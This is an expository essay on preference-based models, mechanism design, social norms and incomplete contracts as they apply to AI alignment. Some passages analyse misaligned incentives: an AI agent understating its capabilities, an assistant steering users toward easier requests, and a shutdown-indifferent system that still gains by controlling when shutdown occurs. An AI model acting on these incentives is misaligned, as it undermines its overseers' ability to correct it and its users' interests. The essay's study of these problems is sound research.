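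In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voting has no equivalent of the second-price auction. They considered rules that pick one winner from any combination of rankings, with at least three alternatives that can win. If honest voting is always best for everyone under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship. In the earlier example with 23 voters, the Borda count gave C 25 points and B 24. Four voters ranked A first, B second and C last. If one of them moves B to the top, B ties with C. If two do, B wins, which all four prefer to C winning.

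Payments help in auctions but don't solve every problem. Suppose a car is worth 5 to its owner and 7 to a buyer, and only they know this. The owner has a reason to overstate her value and the buyer to understate his. One way to make both honest is to charge the buyer the owner's value and pay the owner the buyer's value. Neither can improve the price by lying, but the buyer pays 5, the owner receives 7, and somebody else must supply the other 2.

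Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, no rule can combine honest reporting, voluntary participation and no outside subsidy with trade in every case where the buyer values the car more. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, the best unsubsidised rule lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 3 higher than the seller's, so the two people in the example do not trade. This rule loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

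Designers of school admissions and kidney exchanges work within limits like these. An AI system that mediated between the buyer and the owner would too, unless it could learn their values some other way, such as by reading their messages. Utility models are valuable here because they can show that a proposed institution is impossible before anyone builds it.

### AI agents as participants

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the revelation principle to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are unknown. In the model, a designer sets a reward for each action and can forbid an action by setting its reward to minus infinity. The agent sends the designer a report, receives a recommendation, and then acts. The agent can understate its capabilities but not overstate them.

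If some rule with one round of communication produces an outcome in equilibrium, so does a rule under which the agent honestly reports what it wants and can do, and then follows the recommendation. The proof uses the auctioneer's trick again. It still works because any false report the agent can make under the new rule matches a message it could have sent under the old one. But the new rule must also deter the agent from both lying and disobeying.

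The theorem assumes that AI agents have preferences. Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. An AI system's preferences can be understood literally, as whatever its training has reinforced, or more loosely, as shorthand for consistent behaviour. A system whose choices are coherent and stable acts as if it were maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside it. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models often pass standard tests of consistency, and expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

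The looser view avoids arguments about machine minds, but it requires stable choices. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. An institution that deals with one AI system through thousands of differently worded prompts may then have to treat it as many agents.

### Norms and law as equilibria

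These theorems assume that someone can enforce the rule, but people follow many norms that have no official enforcer. Preference models can explain this too, which is the strongest theoretical case for them.

Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, imagine two groups of herders in a valley. If both graze the same patch, they fight and get 0 each. If one grazes and the other stays away, the grazer gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both stay away, each gets 1. Neither group wants to always give way. They can use a dry riverbed as a boundary, with one group grazing to the north of it and the other to the south. If half the patches lie on each side, each group averages 1.5, and neither gains by crossing while the other keeps to its side. The herders treat the regular pattern that an observer sees as a rule about whose land is whose.

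Other norms require people to give something up. Suppose two people get 2 each if both keep a promise and 1 each if both break it, but if only one breaks it, that person gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. Guala and Hindriks represent the force of a norm as a reduction in the payoff of anyone who violates it. If breaking a promise to someone who keeps theirs reduces the payoff by more than 1, each person does best by keeping the promise when the other does.

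Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, explain how ordinary people could impose such a cost without police. In their model, two buyers each pay a seller a price P in advance. Delivering properly costs the seller c, and he can save that cost by cheating one of them. The buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for one period. A unit of profit next period is worth δ today. A boycott by the cheated buyer alone fails to deter the seller if

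c > δP / (1 + δ),

and a boycott by both buyers deters him if

c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ).

Suppose a seller charges each of two buyers a price P of 10, serving a buyer honestly costs him c, cheating her saves him that cost, and his discount factor δ is 0.9. A boycott by the cheated buyer alone fails to deter cheating when c is above 4.74, but a boycott by both buyers deters it when c is below 6.43. If c is 6, the seller's discounted profit over two periods is 15.2 if he is honest. If he cheats one buyer, it is 17.6 when only she boycotts him and 14 when both do.

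The other buyer has to give up a purchase to punish a wrong done to somebody else. She does so because otherwise everyone would conclude that joint boycotts are over. Suppose she pays 10 for goods worth 20 to her, and an undeterred seller cheats her one time in five. She expects to gain 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 per period, compared with 10 from a seller who never cheats. By boycotting she gives up 6 now, but if the boycott preserves the threat, she gains 4 in every later period, which is worth 36 today.

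Buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need an institution, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, to classify acts as wrongful or not. The institution doesn't need the power to punish, but its verdicts must be useful to those who do. If it recognises only a tenth of the wrongs this buyer suffers, her future gain falls from 36 to 3.6, which is less than the 6 she gives up by boycotting, so she stops and the threat of a boycott no longer deters cheating.

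Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from this. Rules must be general and impersonal so that everyone who helps to enforce them can expect to benefit. Rules must also be stable, or people could learn nothing about the future from a boycott today. People with unusual complaints must be able to get them heard. Hadfield and Weingast point to medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that had legal order without a central enforcer.

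The equilibrium approach also explains why some written rules have little effect. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* describes American highways with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour where many people drive at up to 75. Police rarely fine anyone for going slightly over 65, so drivers have little reason to slow down, and the effective limit is about 75. An AI system that learned traffic rules only from statutes would predict drivers' behaviour poorly.

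### What the equilibrium approach leaves open

People's utilities often do not determine which equilibrium they end up in. The herders could have taken turns on alternate days instead of using the riverbed. So a designer who knew everyone's preferences perfectly could still fail to predict which rules they would settle on. Guala and Hindriks accept that game theory does not explain which signals people coordinate on, and leave the question to history, psychology and biology. *What is Law?* does not try to explain how institutions arise or how people choose between them. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) add that they cannot yet say how to build legal order in places that lack it.

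The approach also leaves open why people regard a rule as binding. The cost of breaking a promise may stand for guilt, fear of punishment, other people's resentment, or a belief that there is good reason to keep it. Guala and Hindriks deliberately don't choose between these explanations, since they think several are probably right. But the differences can affect predictions. Suppose two judges both step aside from cases involving relatives, one because she fears a reprimand and the other because she thinks a judge should. They behave the same way, and a model can give both the same cost for staying on the case. But if nobody else knows that the judge is related to one of the parties, only the second judge still has a reason to step aside.

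Theorists also disagree about whether equilibria belong in the definition of an institution. In a commentary on *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that the equilibrium theory is fundamental. In another commentary on the same paper, *On defining institutions*, Hodgson (2015) argues that a definition should not depend on outcomes of behaviour, and prefers to define institutions by their rules. The choice of definition affects what it means to align an AI system with an institution. On a road where the limit is 65 but drivers usually go 75, a self-driving car would fit in by driving at 75 if the institution is the equilibrium, but should keep to 65 if the institution is the rule.

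### Incomplete contracts

Nobody can write a rule that covers every situation, whoever enforces it. An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not say what should happen in every situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. Neither party meant it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but it does not state these exceptions.

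*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward functions used to train AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | Designers overlook side effects |
| Careful drafting takes time and money | So does careful engineering |
| A court cannot verify some facts | Engineers do not know how to make a system learn some goals |
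| The parties plan to renegotiate, or to let a court decide | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that gaps in a reward function are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them. Economists have studied how to plan for similar gaps in contracts. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, designers may protect goals they can't measure by weakening a machine's reward for the ones they can.

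Economists also suggest giving control to the party who makes the most important decisions that the contract doesn't cover, sometimes by selling that party the business. For a social media company, selling the business to its recommender would mean rewarding the system for everything that users, advertisers and others value about the platform. To do that, the company would need the information about users' values that clicks don't provide.

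The paper's main argument concerns how people fill gaps in contracts. Suppose a robot's reward depends only on how many boxes it carries across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over. A human worker on the same terms walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, a court might make her pay, her employer might fire her, others might hear of it, and she would feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply the missing terms, and because both parties know this, they are willing to sign an incomplete contract.

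Adding a rule against breaking vases would not be enough. The boxes might contain medical supplies for injured people, in which case nobody would mind about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it would make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose instead to build systems that can predict what a community would condemn, and count it as a cost:

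adjusted reward = task reward − penalty × probability that the community condemns the act.

Suppose the robot saves time worth 2 by walking through the vase, and the penalty is 10. If the probability of condemnation is 90%, the expected penalty is 9 and the robot goes around. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies and the probability of condemnation is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the robot goes straight through.

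The robot still maximises a utility function, but an essential part of that function does not come from anyone's preference ranking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that a community's norms "will not be reducible to preferences", because they emerge from how people interact. Someone's preference about the vase may itself result from how she expects others to react. The boycott model, which Hadfield helped to develop, is compatible with this claim. Although it starts from individual preferences, the buyers' preferences do not determine what counts as cheating, so they need an institution to decide. Both works therefore give more support to adding information about norms to preference models than to discarding the models.

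The argument rests on an analogy, and its conclusion that any robust solution to alignment must draw on norms from outside the reward function is a conjecture. The analogy is weakest on enforcement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that penalties such as damages and lost business seem hard to apply to machines, and they suggest replicating guilt and shame instead. The penalty in the formula serves this purpose, but the designers have to choose its size, and if they set it too low, the robot will break vases even when it has identified breaking them as wrong.

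### Later uses of the idea

In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply incomplete contracting to language models. They treat an action and its reward as a contract between the developer and the model. A model that learns to write long answers because raters score them highly is exploiting a gap in the contract. To fill such gaps, they look to social norms, economic methods for dividing benefits fairly, and legal and political practices such as outside oversight and written principles. They also see the gaps as an opportunity for affected people to help decide what fills them. They deliberately leave out technical details, so their work broadens the research programme without testing it. Researchers have since begun experimenting with norms and sanctions for AI agents.

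*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building institutions into the AI system itself. Chai compares training from human feedback to a city without property rights, where police have to correct every act. The alternative divides an AI system into modules for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which compete for computing resources. Designers would set the boundaries between modules and the terms of competition so that each module does best by behaving in an aligned way. People would still choose the structure, set its parameters and monitor the results. Chai claims only that good design can make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable.

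Chai's proposal is a conceptual argument. A module might gain by cheating, just as a factory might save money by polluting. Chai's answer is to count norms and customs as part of the market, so that the links between modules can penalise cheating. This leaves a gap, because the designer must first decide what counts as cheating. In the boycott model, people outside the seller's control make that decision and can revise it.

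### Incentives that change preferences

The theorems so far assume that people's preferences stay fixed when the rules change. Hwang and Bowles (2017) describe this as the standard approach in mechanism design, in which an incentive works only by changing the costs or benefits of an act. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) drops this assumption and lets people's concern for others and for ethical norms depend on the incentives they face. Economists call it crowding out when an incentive reduces moral or intrinsic motivation.

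A simple formula illustrates the problem. Let m be a landlord's moral motivation to return deposits on time, f the fine for being late, and d the drop in moral motivation once there is any fine at all. Then

total motivation = m + f − d.

Suppose returning a deposit on time is a burden of 4 to him, and m is 5. With no fine, he returns it on time, because 5 is more than 4. If d is 3, a fine of 1 reduces his motivation to 5 + 1 − 3 = 3, and he starts returning deposits late. A fine of 3 brings his motivation back to 5. A planner who ignored d would have expected the fine of 1 to raise his motivation to 6.

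If the landlord were less conscientious, with m = 3, that planner would think a fine slightly above 1 was enough, but it would have to be above 4. Someone who knows about crowding out may therefore use incentives less or more than someone who does not. *Social Preferences and Public Economics* points out that incentives can also strengthen moral motivation, in which case d is negative. A fine might strengthen the landlord's motivation by showing that other people take late payment seriously. The formula does not predict whether d is positive or negative, so planners have to find out by experiment.

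In 2006 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed that crowding out can occur even if preferences stay fixed, provided that people care about their reputations. Suppose half the population is generous and gives blood for free, and the rest give only for money. An unpaid donor is clearly generous, but when payment leads everyone to donate, an observer can only conclude that a donor has a 50% chance of being generous. If being known as generous is worth 4 to a donor, being thought 50% likely to be generous is worth 2, and a payment of 1 doesn't make up for the loss.

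This is a good defence of preference models because it explains a change in behaviour without assuming a change in what people want. It also makes a different prediction from the formula for the landlord. If reputation is the cause, secret payments should do no harm, but if the payment itself weakens people's moral motivation, secrecy should not help.

The revelation principle can fail when people's preferences depend on the rules. *Efficient incentives* (2024) notes that it fails in a 2016 model by Bierbrauer and Netzer, where preferences depend on which messages the mechanism allows, and avoids the problem by assuming preferences that do not depend on the mechanism. The problem arises because people who care about intentions judge an act partly by its alternatives. For example, a seller who tells the truth may seem kind only if she could have lied. Replacing a complicated rule with a simple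 honest one can therefore change how people respond to the remaining options, even if it removes only options that nobody used. The dinner guest's choice to leave the last apple depended on her options in the same way.

Changing preferences also make it harder to judge whether a rule is an improvement. Suppose the fine leads the landlord to think of late payment as a service he can buy, so he comes to prefer paying the fine to hurrying. He is content with this now, but with his old preferences he would have disapproved of becoming someone who neglects his obligations. Neither the old utility function nor the new one determines which of the two the court should use to evaluate the fine.

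## Philosophical arguments about what preferences leave out

Some philosophers and economists think the difficulty of judging the landlord's fine is general. They argue that a ranking of outcomes leaves out information people need to judge a choice, or the rules under which others choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring these arguments to AI. They object to each of the four claims that make up the preferentist approach:

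| Preferentist claim | Main objections |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise utility | People make systematic mistakes, cannot always trade one value off against another, and build their preferences out of reasons |
| Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility | A rational agent may leave some options unranked, and the theory does not show which preferences are acceptable |
| An AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences | Her preferences change over time and conflict across contexts |
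| An AI system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not track welfare or what is acceptable, and people want AI for different purposes |

They would rather align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have agreed on. Their paper is a broad review, and they do not offer it as a decisive argument for any single thesis.

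Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about the design of institutions. In an undated draft of their research plan, they group microeconomics, game theory, mechanism design, welfare economics and social choice theory under the name "Standard Institution Design Toolkit", and list three faults in how these fields describe people. Other people cannot inspect an agent's preferences, the preferences refer to no underlying idea of what is good, and they leave out shared norms and group identities. The label is too sweeping, so the criticism depends on the particular arguments behind it. Bowles and Hwang, for example, are economists who allow for incentives changing people's moral motives, and the boycott model uses game theory to explain how buyers enforce a shared standard.

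### Choices mix values with habit and pressure

IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, observes that most widely deployed AI systems rest on an assumption: if they behave in line with people's preferences, they will also behave in line with people's values. The oldest objection to this runs as follows:

1. People choose because of what they value, but also from habit, social pressure, addiction and haste.
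2. A revealed preference contains only the fact that someone took one option and left another.
3. So revealed preferences alone cannot show what a person values.

Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts her career before her relationships. Her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argues that if an economist defines preference by choice and utility by preference, then everyone who chooses consistently maximises her own utility by definition, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen objects that this approach ignores evidence about people's preferences and welfare other than their choices. He also objects that it treats a choice as a sign of welfare when it may be a compromise among several considerations.

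The requirement of consistency gives the theory some content, but it is hard to test. Suppose a man drinks tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. He may be inconsistent, his taste may have changed, or he may like variety, and his two choices fit all three explanations. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. For example, we can see that the dinner guest who leaves the last apple is consistent once we know that she is being polite.

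A defender of utility theory can accept this and reply that the theory was always meant to be combined with an account of people's motives. *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) finds that modern versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's criticism, but that the criticism still matters outside consumer choice and markets. Courts, professions and public agencies are among the settings where it would still matter.

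Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the method by "laundering" preferences, or filtering out choices that do not reflect what a person really wants. Some exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction. Others ask what a person would prefer if she were fully informed, or which of her preferences she would like to have. A recommender built this way would ignore the two hours a user spent scrolling one evening and later regretted.

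Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences don't settle what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice, so somebody must decide. Consider a gambler and a violinist who each spend six hours a day on their pursuit, lose sleep over it and neglect their friends. Most people would discard the gambler's choices and keep the violinist's, because they think music is worth such devotion. Laundering also can only remove choices from the user's record. Removing the evenings she regrets doesn't reveal that she wanted to see her friends.

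Asking someone directly about her preferences raises the problem again. The number of possible comparisons is unlimited, so an interviewer must select a few. To find out whether she values integrity, the interviewer has to ask about honesty when it is unkind and promises that have become hard to keep. The interviewer must already know what integrity is to choose those questions.

Edelman and colleagues are right that choices are not enough, but they do not show that laundering preferences is useless. We can correct the choice of a diner who misread the menu by appealing only to her own aims. The user's regret is also her own judgement, not an outsider's theory of the good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend a kind of laundering. They would model people's mistakes as the result of limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought.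 Laundering is hard when the same pressure has shaped both what a person chooses and what she would say on reflection.

In those cases someone else has to supply the standard, and may impose it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing, but warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life can push users towards a narrow set of values. They would let each user choose between a system that follows her instructions and one that holds her to her long-term goals. This leaves the choice of standard to the user, but a regulator who sets one rule for a whole platform cannot offer each user that choice.

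### Acting against one's own ranking

Sen's other argument is about people who know what they would prefer but do something else. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his distinction between two ways of caring about others. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If you feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment.

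Commitment matters because it separates what a person chooses from what is good for her. A judge who steps aside from her brother's case may want to stay on it. If people act on promises and duties in this way, a model that takes every choice to show what the chooser prefers for herself misdescribes them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for acting, not in the welfare a person expects. Someone who stops a beating may feel better afterwards and still have acted from commitment, if feeling better was not why she did it. On this reading, even a perfect measure of welfare would not distinguish the two. Sen concluded in *Rational Fools* that a single preference ranking is too simple, and suggested adding rankings of rankings, so that a person can rank the preferences she would like to act on.

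The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the best reply. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012), he argues that economists should reject two definitions of preference that he attributes to Sen, by choice and by expected advantage. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he holds that a preference is a person's own comparison of two options in light of everything she thinks relevant, including her duties. On this account, the judge would like to stay on the case but prefers, all things considered, to step aside, so she does not act against her preferences.

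Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that economics doesn't need a definition like Hausman's and that economists don't use his, though he thinks Hausman has articulated a useful model of the theory. Even if Angner is right, Hausman's definition answers the charge that preference models must treat people as selfish.

But with this definition, the model can predict less. An observer who knows only that the judge prefers stepping aside from her brother's case to hearing it cannot predict what she will do next month, when one of the parties is her former business partner. The observer could easily predict it after learning that she steps aside whenever the public might doubt her impartiality. Hausman's account allows for this knowledge, because a person can have grounds for an evaluation. The prediction then comes from those grounds and the assumption that they will stay the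 same. Without the grounds, the theory predicts only that her choices will be consistent, and the example of the man with the tea and coffee shows that consistency may rule out very little.

The definition also separates preference from welfare. Suppose the judge's utility is 5 for stepping aside and 3 for staying. If we measure welfare by adding up utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem suggests, we count a gain of 2 for her when she steps aside, although she has given up something she wanted. The sum measures how far people get what they judge best overall, which may be quite different from how well off they are.

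Similar confusions arise in training AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement about what is best overall, and that developers also confuse these overall judgements with answers to narrower questions. A rater asked to pick the less harmful of two responses is applying a standard, as a judge does, and may find the other response more useful and more fun to read. A reward model that treats her choice as a general preference omits the fact that she was judging only which response was less harmful.

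### Values that people cannot rank against each other

A utility function requires a complete ranking, so it cannot represent someone who prefers neither of two options but does not consider them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

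A small bonus can test whether she is indifferent. If the two options were exactly equal to her, an extra €100 for staying would make staying better. But she may well find that she is as torn as before. No pair of numbers can represent this, because adding a small amount to one of two equal numbers makes it the larger.

A set of numbers can represent the preferences of someone who can't rank two options. Suppose she is deciding whether to stay or move. On scales from 0 to 10, staying scores 9 for freedom and 2 for security, while moving scores 1 and 9. She is sure only that freedom deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight, with security getting the rest. At 30%, staying scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 overall and moving scores 6.6. At 70%, staying scores 6.9 and moving 3.4. She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher at every weight she accepts. Neither does here, and adding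 €100 to one of them wouldn't change that.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences. This matters for institutions because a system with a complete utility function will rank options that people have not ranked themselves. If a city's residents have not decided how much parkland to give up for housing, but the planning software has an exchange rate between the two, whoever set that rate has made the decision for them.

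#### Can others exploit an agent with gaps?

The standard reply is that incomplete preferences are irrational because other people can exploit them. This adapts a well-known argument against cyclic preferences, called the money pump. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay a little each time to swap B for A, A for C, and C for B. She ends up with B again but has less money, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

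The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed a money pump for preferences with gaps. Suppose the woman can stay with €10,000 in savings, and a trader offers to let her move instead. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers to let her stay with €9,000. She has no preference between this and moving, so she may accept again, which leaves her €1,000 worse off than when she began.

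Each swap is permissible on its own, but she doesn't have to make both. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that she never accept something worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the option of staying with €10,000, she would refuse to stay with €9,000. The rule lets her keep the gap in her preferences without ever being certain to lose money. Sami Petersen has developed a more general rule for planning ahead that gives her the same protection.

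Gustafsson's side can object that what an agent gave up earlier should not affect what it is rational for her to do now, since only the options still open to her matter. The dispute depends on this principle, which is more plausible for a solitary gambler than for an institution. Courts let their earlier decisions limit later ones, and few people think this is irrational.

The coherence arguments therefore prove less than AI researchers have often assumed. They show that an agent is exposed to sure losses if its preferences are cyclic or its betting odds break the rules of probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes complete preferences as an axiom, so it does not show that every rational agent must have them. Many decision theorists require only that an agent could fill in the gaps in its preferences without contradiction, as the woman could by settling on a weight of 50%.

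Knowing that an AI system has complete preferences would also tell us little about how it will behave. For example, a machine that does nothing maximises a utility function that gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many utility functions are too hard for any realistic agent to maximise consistently, so even a very capable system may do better by approximating.

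#### Gaps as a safety measure

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think gaps in an AI system's preferences could be useful. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 5 for each easy request and 2 for each hard one, and tries to maximise the total over its conversations. It has a reason to talk its user into asking for easier things. Building on work by Thornley, they suggest that the assistant should have complete preferences within a task but none between tasks. It would still do each task well, but would have no reason to prefer one request over another.

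Critics in online discussions of the paper were not persuaded. One described a system that has no preference between working and being shut down, but prefers working with good luck to working with bad luck. It has a 90% chance of good luck, and can shut itself down after finding out which it has. If it shuts down half the time regardless of its luck, the results are 45% working with good luck, 5% working with bad luck and 50% shutdown. If it instead commits beforehand to shutting down every time it has bad luck and 44.4% of the time when it has good luck, the results are 50% working with good luck and 50% shutdown. Shutdown is as likely as before and the work goes better, so the system has a reason to control when shutdown happens, which the designers wanted to avoid. Thornley has acknowledged similar cases as a limitation of his proposal.

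The critics also noted that an agent which plans ahead by Petersen's rule behaves as if it had picked a complete ranking at the start, so designers might as well pick one themselves. The reply was that such an agent could equally have picked a different plan. These objections weaken the case for building machines with gaps in their preferences, but they do much less to weaken the claim that people have such gaps. It also still matters who picks the ranking in the city with the parkland.

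### Rankings without reasons

Edelman and colleagues conclude that a model that represents only people's preference rankings before and after a change cannot distinguish moral learning from arbitrary drift. Most people believe that the abolition of slavery was moral progress, but such a model would show only that a society once ranked slavery above abolition and later ranked abolition above slavery. It would represent a change in the opposite direction the same way, with the rankings swapped. Abolition looks like learning because of the reasons people gave for it, such as the principle that all human beings have equal dignity.

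The same gap affects present disagreements. Suppose one group ranks free speech above the moderation of harmful posts because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks moderation higher because abuse damages people's dignity and safety. A mediator who has only the two rankings can side with the larger group or choose a policy halfway between them. A mediator who also knows the reasons might propose leaving harsh criticism online and removing threats, since threats don't help people find the truth.

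The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have shown that a formal theory of choice can include reasons. In their reason-based theory, every option has properties, and at any time some of those properties motivate the person choosing. She compares two options by comparing the motivating properties that each one has. Dietrich and List impose two conditions:

- If two options have the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them.
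- If a new property starts to motivate her and neither option has it, her preference between the two stays the same.

They prove that preferences that meet these conditions all come from one underlying ranking of sets of properties, which they call a weighing relation. The proof relies on a technical assumption about which properties can motivate her together.

In the landlord's case, keeping the deposit has the property "brings in money", and returning it has the property "keeps a promise". At first only money motivates him, so he compares {money} with an empty set and keeps the deposit. Later he comes to care about promises. He now compares {money} with {promise}, and because his weighing relation ranks {promise} higher, he returns the deposit. His preference has reversed although the weighing relation has not changed. The theory also extends to new options, because these can have familiar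 properties.

This is a good reply to the claim that a formal model of choice cannot contain reasons, but it only partly solves the problem of moral learning. Suppose a real-estate seminar later persuades the landlord that keeping promises is foolish. The property "keeps a promise" stops motivating him, and he goes back to keeping deposits. In the model, this change and his earlier one are both changes in which properties motivate him. To call one learning and the other drift, we still need a standard for good reasons, for instance that a change counts as learning if it corrects an oversight.

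This reply also involves conceding a good deal, because a preferentist model by definition does not represent reasons. Dietrich and List have therefore extended the approach that Edelman and colleagues attack. Edelman and colleagues recognise that some economists and decision theorists model deliberate changes of preference, and they regard the most ambitious of these models as hybrids of the preference approach and their own. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much structure a model of reasons should have, which is a question for those building replacements for preferentist models.

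### Preferences formed by using AI

The difference between learning and drift matters more when an AI system helps form the preferences it serves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people build their preferences partly through interaction with other people and with technology, rather than simply having them for a system to discover. A system that satisfies preferences therefore also influences the preferences it will later have to satisfy.

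They support this with research from psychology and economics. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also change depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing itself tends to make people like what they picked more and what they rejected less, especially if their original preference was weak. Asking a rater to compare two answers may therefore help create the preference that the developer wants to measure.

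Kanwal and Tran also distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. A recommender that shifts the first layer may leave the others unchanged, so that the user scrolls every evening but still wishes she saw more of her friends. It is more worrying when the other layers shift too. Suppose she rates her social life at 6 out of 10 because she rarely sees her friends. After a year with an AI companion, she no longer wants to see them and rates her social life at 9, which counts as a success by the standard of preference satisfaction.

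In their draft, Edelman and colleagues call this kind of outcome "value collapse", in which a person loses touch with the many things she cared about and pursues a simple measure such as money or status. They think AI systems may appear to help people while reshaping their values into forms that are easier to satisfy.

Economists have models in which preferences change, such as when people put too much weight on immediate rewards or when hunger alters their choices. These models can predict that the user will lose interest in her friends, but they do not establish whether that is a loss. Kanwal and Tran therefore add that changes in a person's preferences should be coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, that they should leave her more capable, and that she should endorse them on reflection. These requirements are another form of laundering, applied to changes instead of choices,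 and they also need a justification from outside the preferences.

Much of the research that Kanwal and Tran cite concerns surveys, purchases and older media, so it makes large effects from AI plausible but does not measure them. Influence on preferences is not always bad. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and health agencies try to make smokers want to quit. Asking AI developers to leave preferences alone therefore does not avoid the question of which influences are acceptable.

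### Rules that create a practice

The philosopher John Searle called rules constitutive if they create the activity they govern. Checkmate could not exist without the rules of chess, whereas people could still drive without speed limits. Institutions have many constitutive rules. Because of them, a judge gives a ruling when she pronounces in court that a landlord must pay, but only an opinion if she says the same words in a café.

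Edelman and colleagues use this distinction against preference models:

1. Some rules determine what an act is. In a given culture, for example, bowing is how people show respect.
2. A preference ranks acts or outcomes, but does not explain what makes an act count as respect.
3. So a model built from preferences misses part of what people do when they follow such rules.

They think the omission leads to poor explanations. A modeller who sees people applaud after a concert may add a private reward for clapping or look for some benefit that clappers receive. Neither explanation captures the fact that clapping is how an audience expresses appreciation.

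Guala and Hindriks, who analysed the herders and the riverbed, give the strongest answer. They argue that a constitutive rule can be translated into ordinary rules about behaviour, plus a new word that stands for those rules. "The land north of the riverbed is ours" means roughly that one group grazes there and the other stays away. On their account, "property" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that game theory can already explain.

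The translation works well for describing what people do while conditions stay the same, but less well when conditions change. If a flood moves the riverbed, the herders could read the old instructions as placing the boundary along the river's new course or its old one. To choose, they will probably ask what the boundary was for. An AI agent that has learned only where each group grazes has no basis for joining that discussion.

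The outcomes that people prefer can also depend on social rules that a preference model does not describe. A modeller can include "a ruling in her favour" in a tenant's preference ranking and give it a utility, but that description relies on the rules that make some words a ruling. The modeller can still use a utility function to predict whether she will sue. However, an AI system that has to recognise rulings, signatures, promises or apologies needs a separate account of the practices in which these things exist.

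Edelman and colleagues extend the argument from what people do to how they decide. Suppose two people each choose between A and B without communicating. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Almost everyone would choose A. But a person who reasons only about her own best response should choose whatever she expects the other to choose, and this reasoning gives her no grounds for expecting either option. Some people avoid this problem by asking what *we* should do. Others ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do, or what someone in their role ought to do.

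A game theorist can respond that A is the obvious focal point, or add a rule that players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Such rules predict the right choice here, but the theorist has added them to individual maximisation rather than derived them from it. Edelman and colleagues' argument does not settle how often people reason as members of a group, which is a question for experiments.

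### Coherent preferences that do harm

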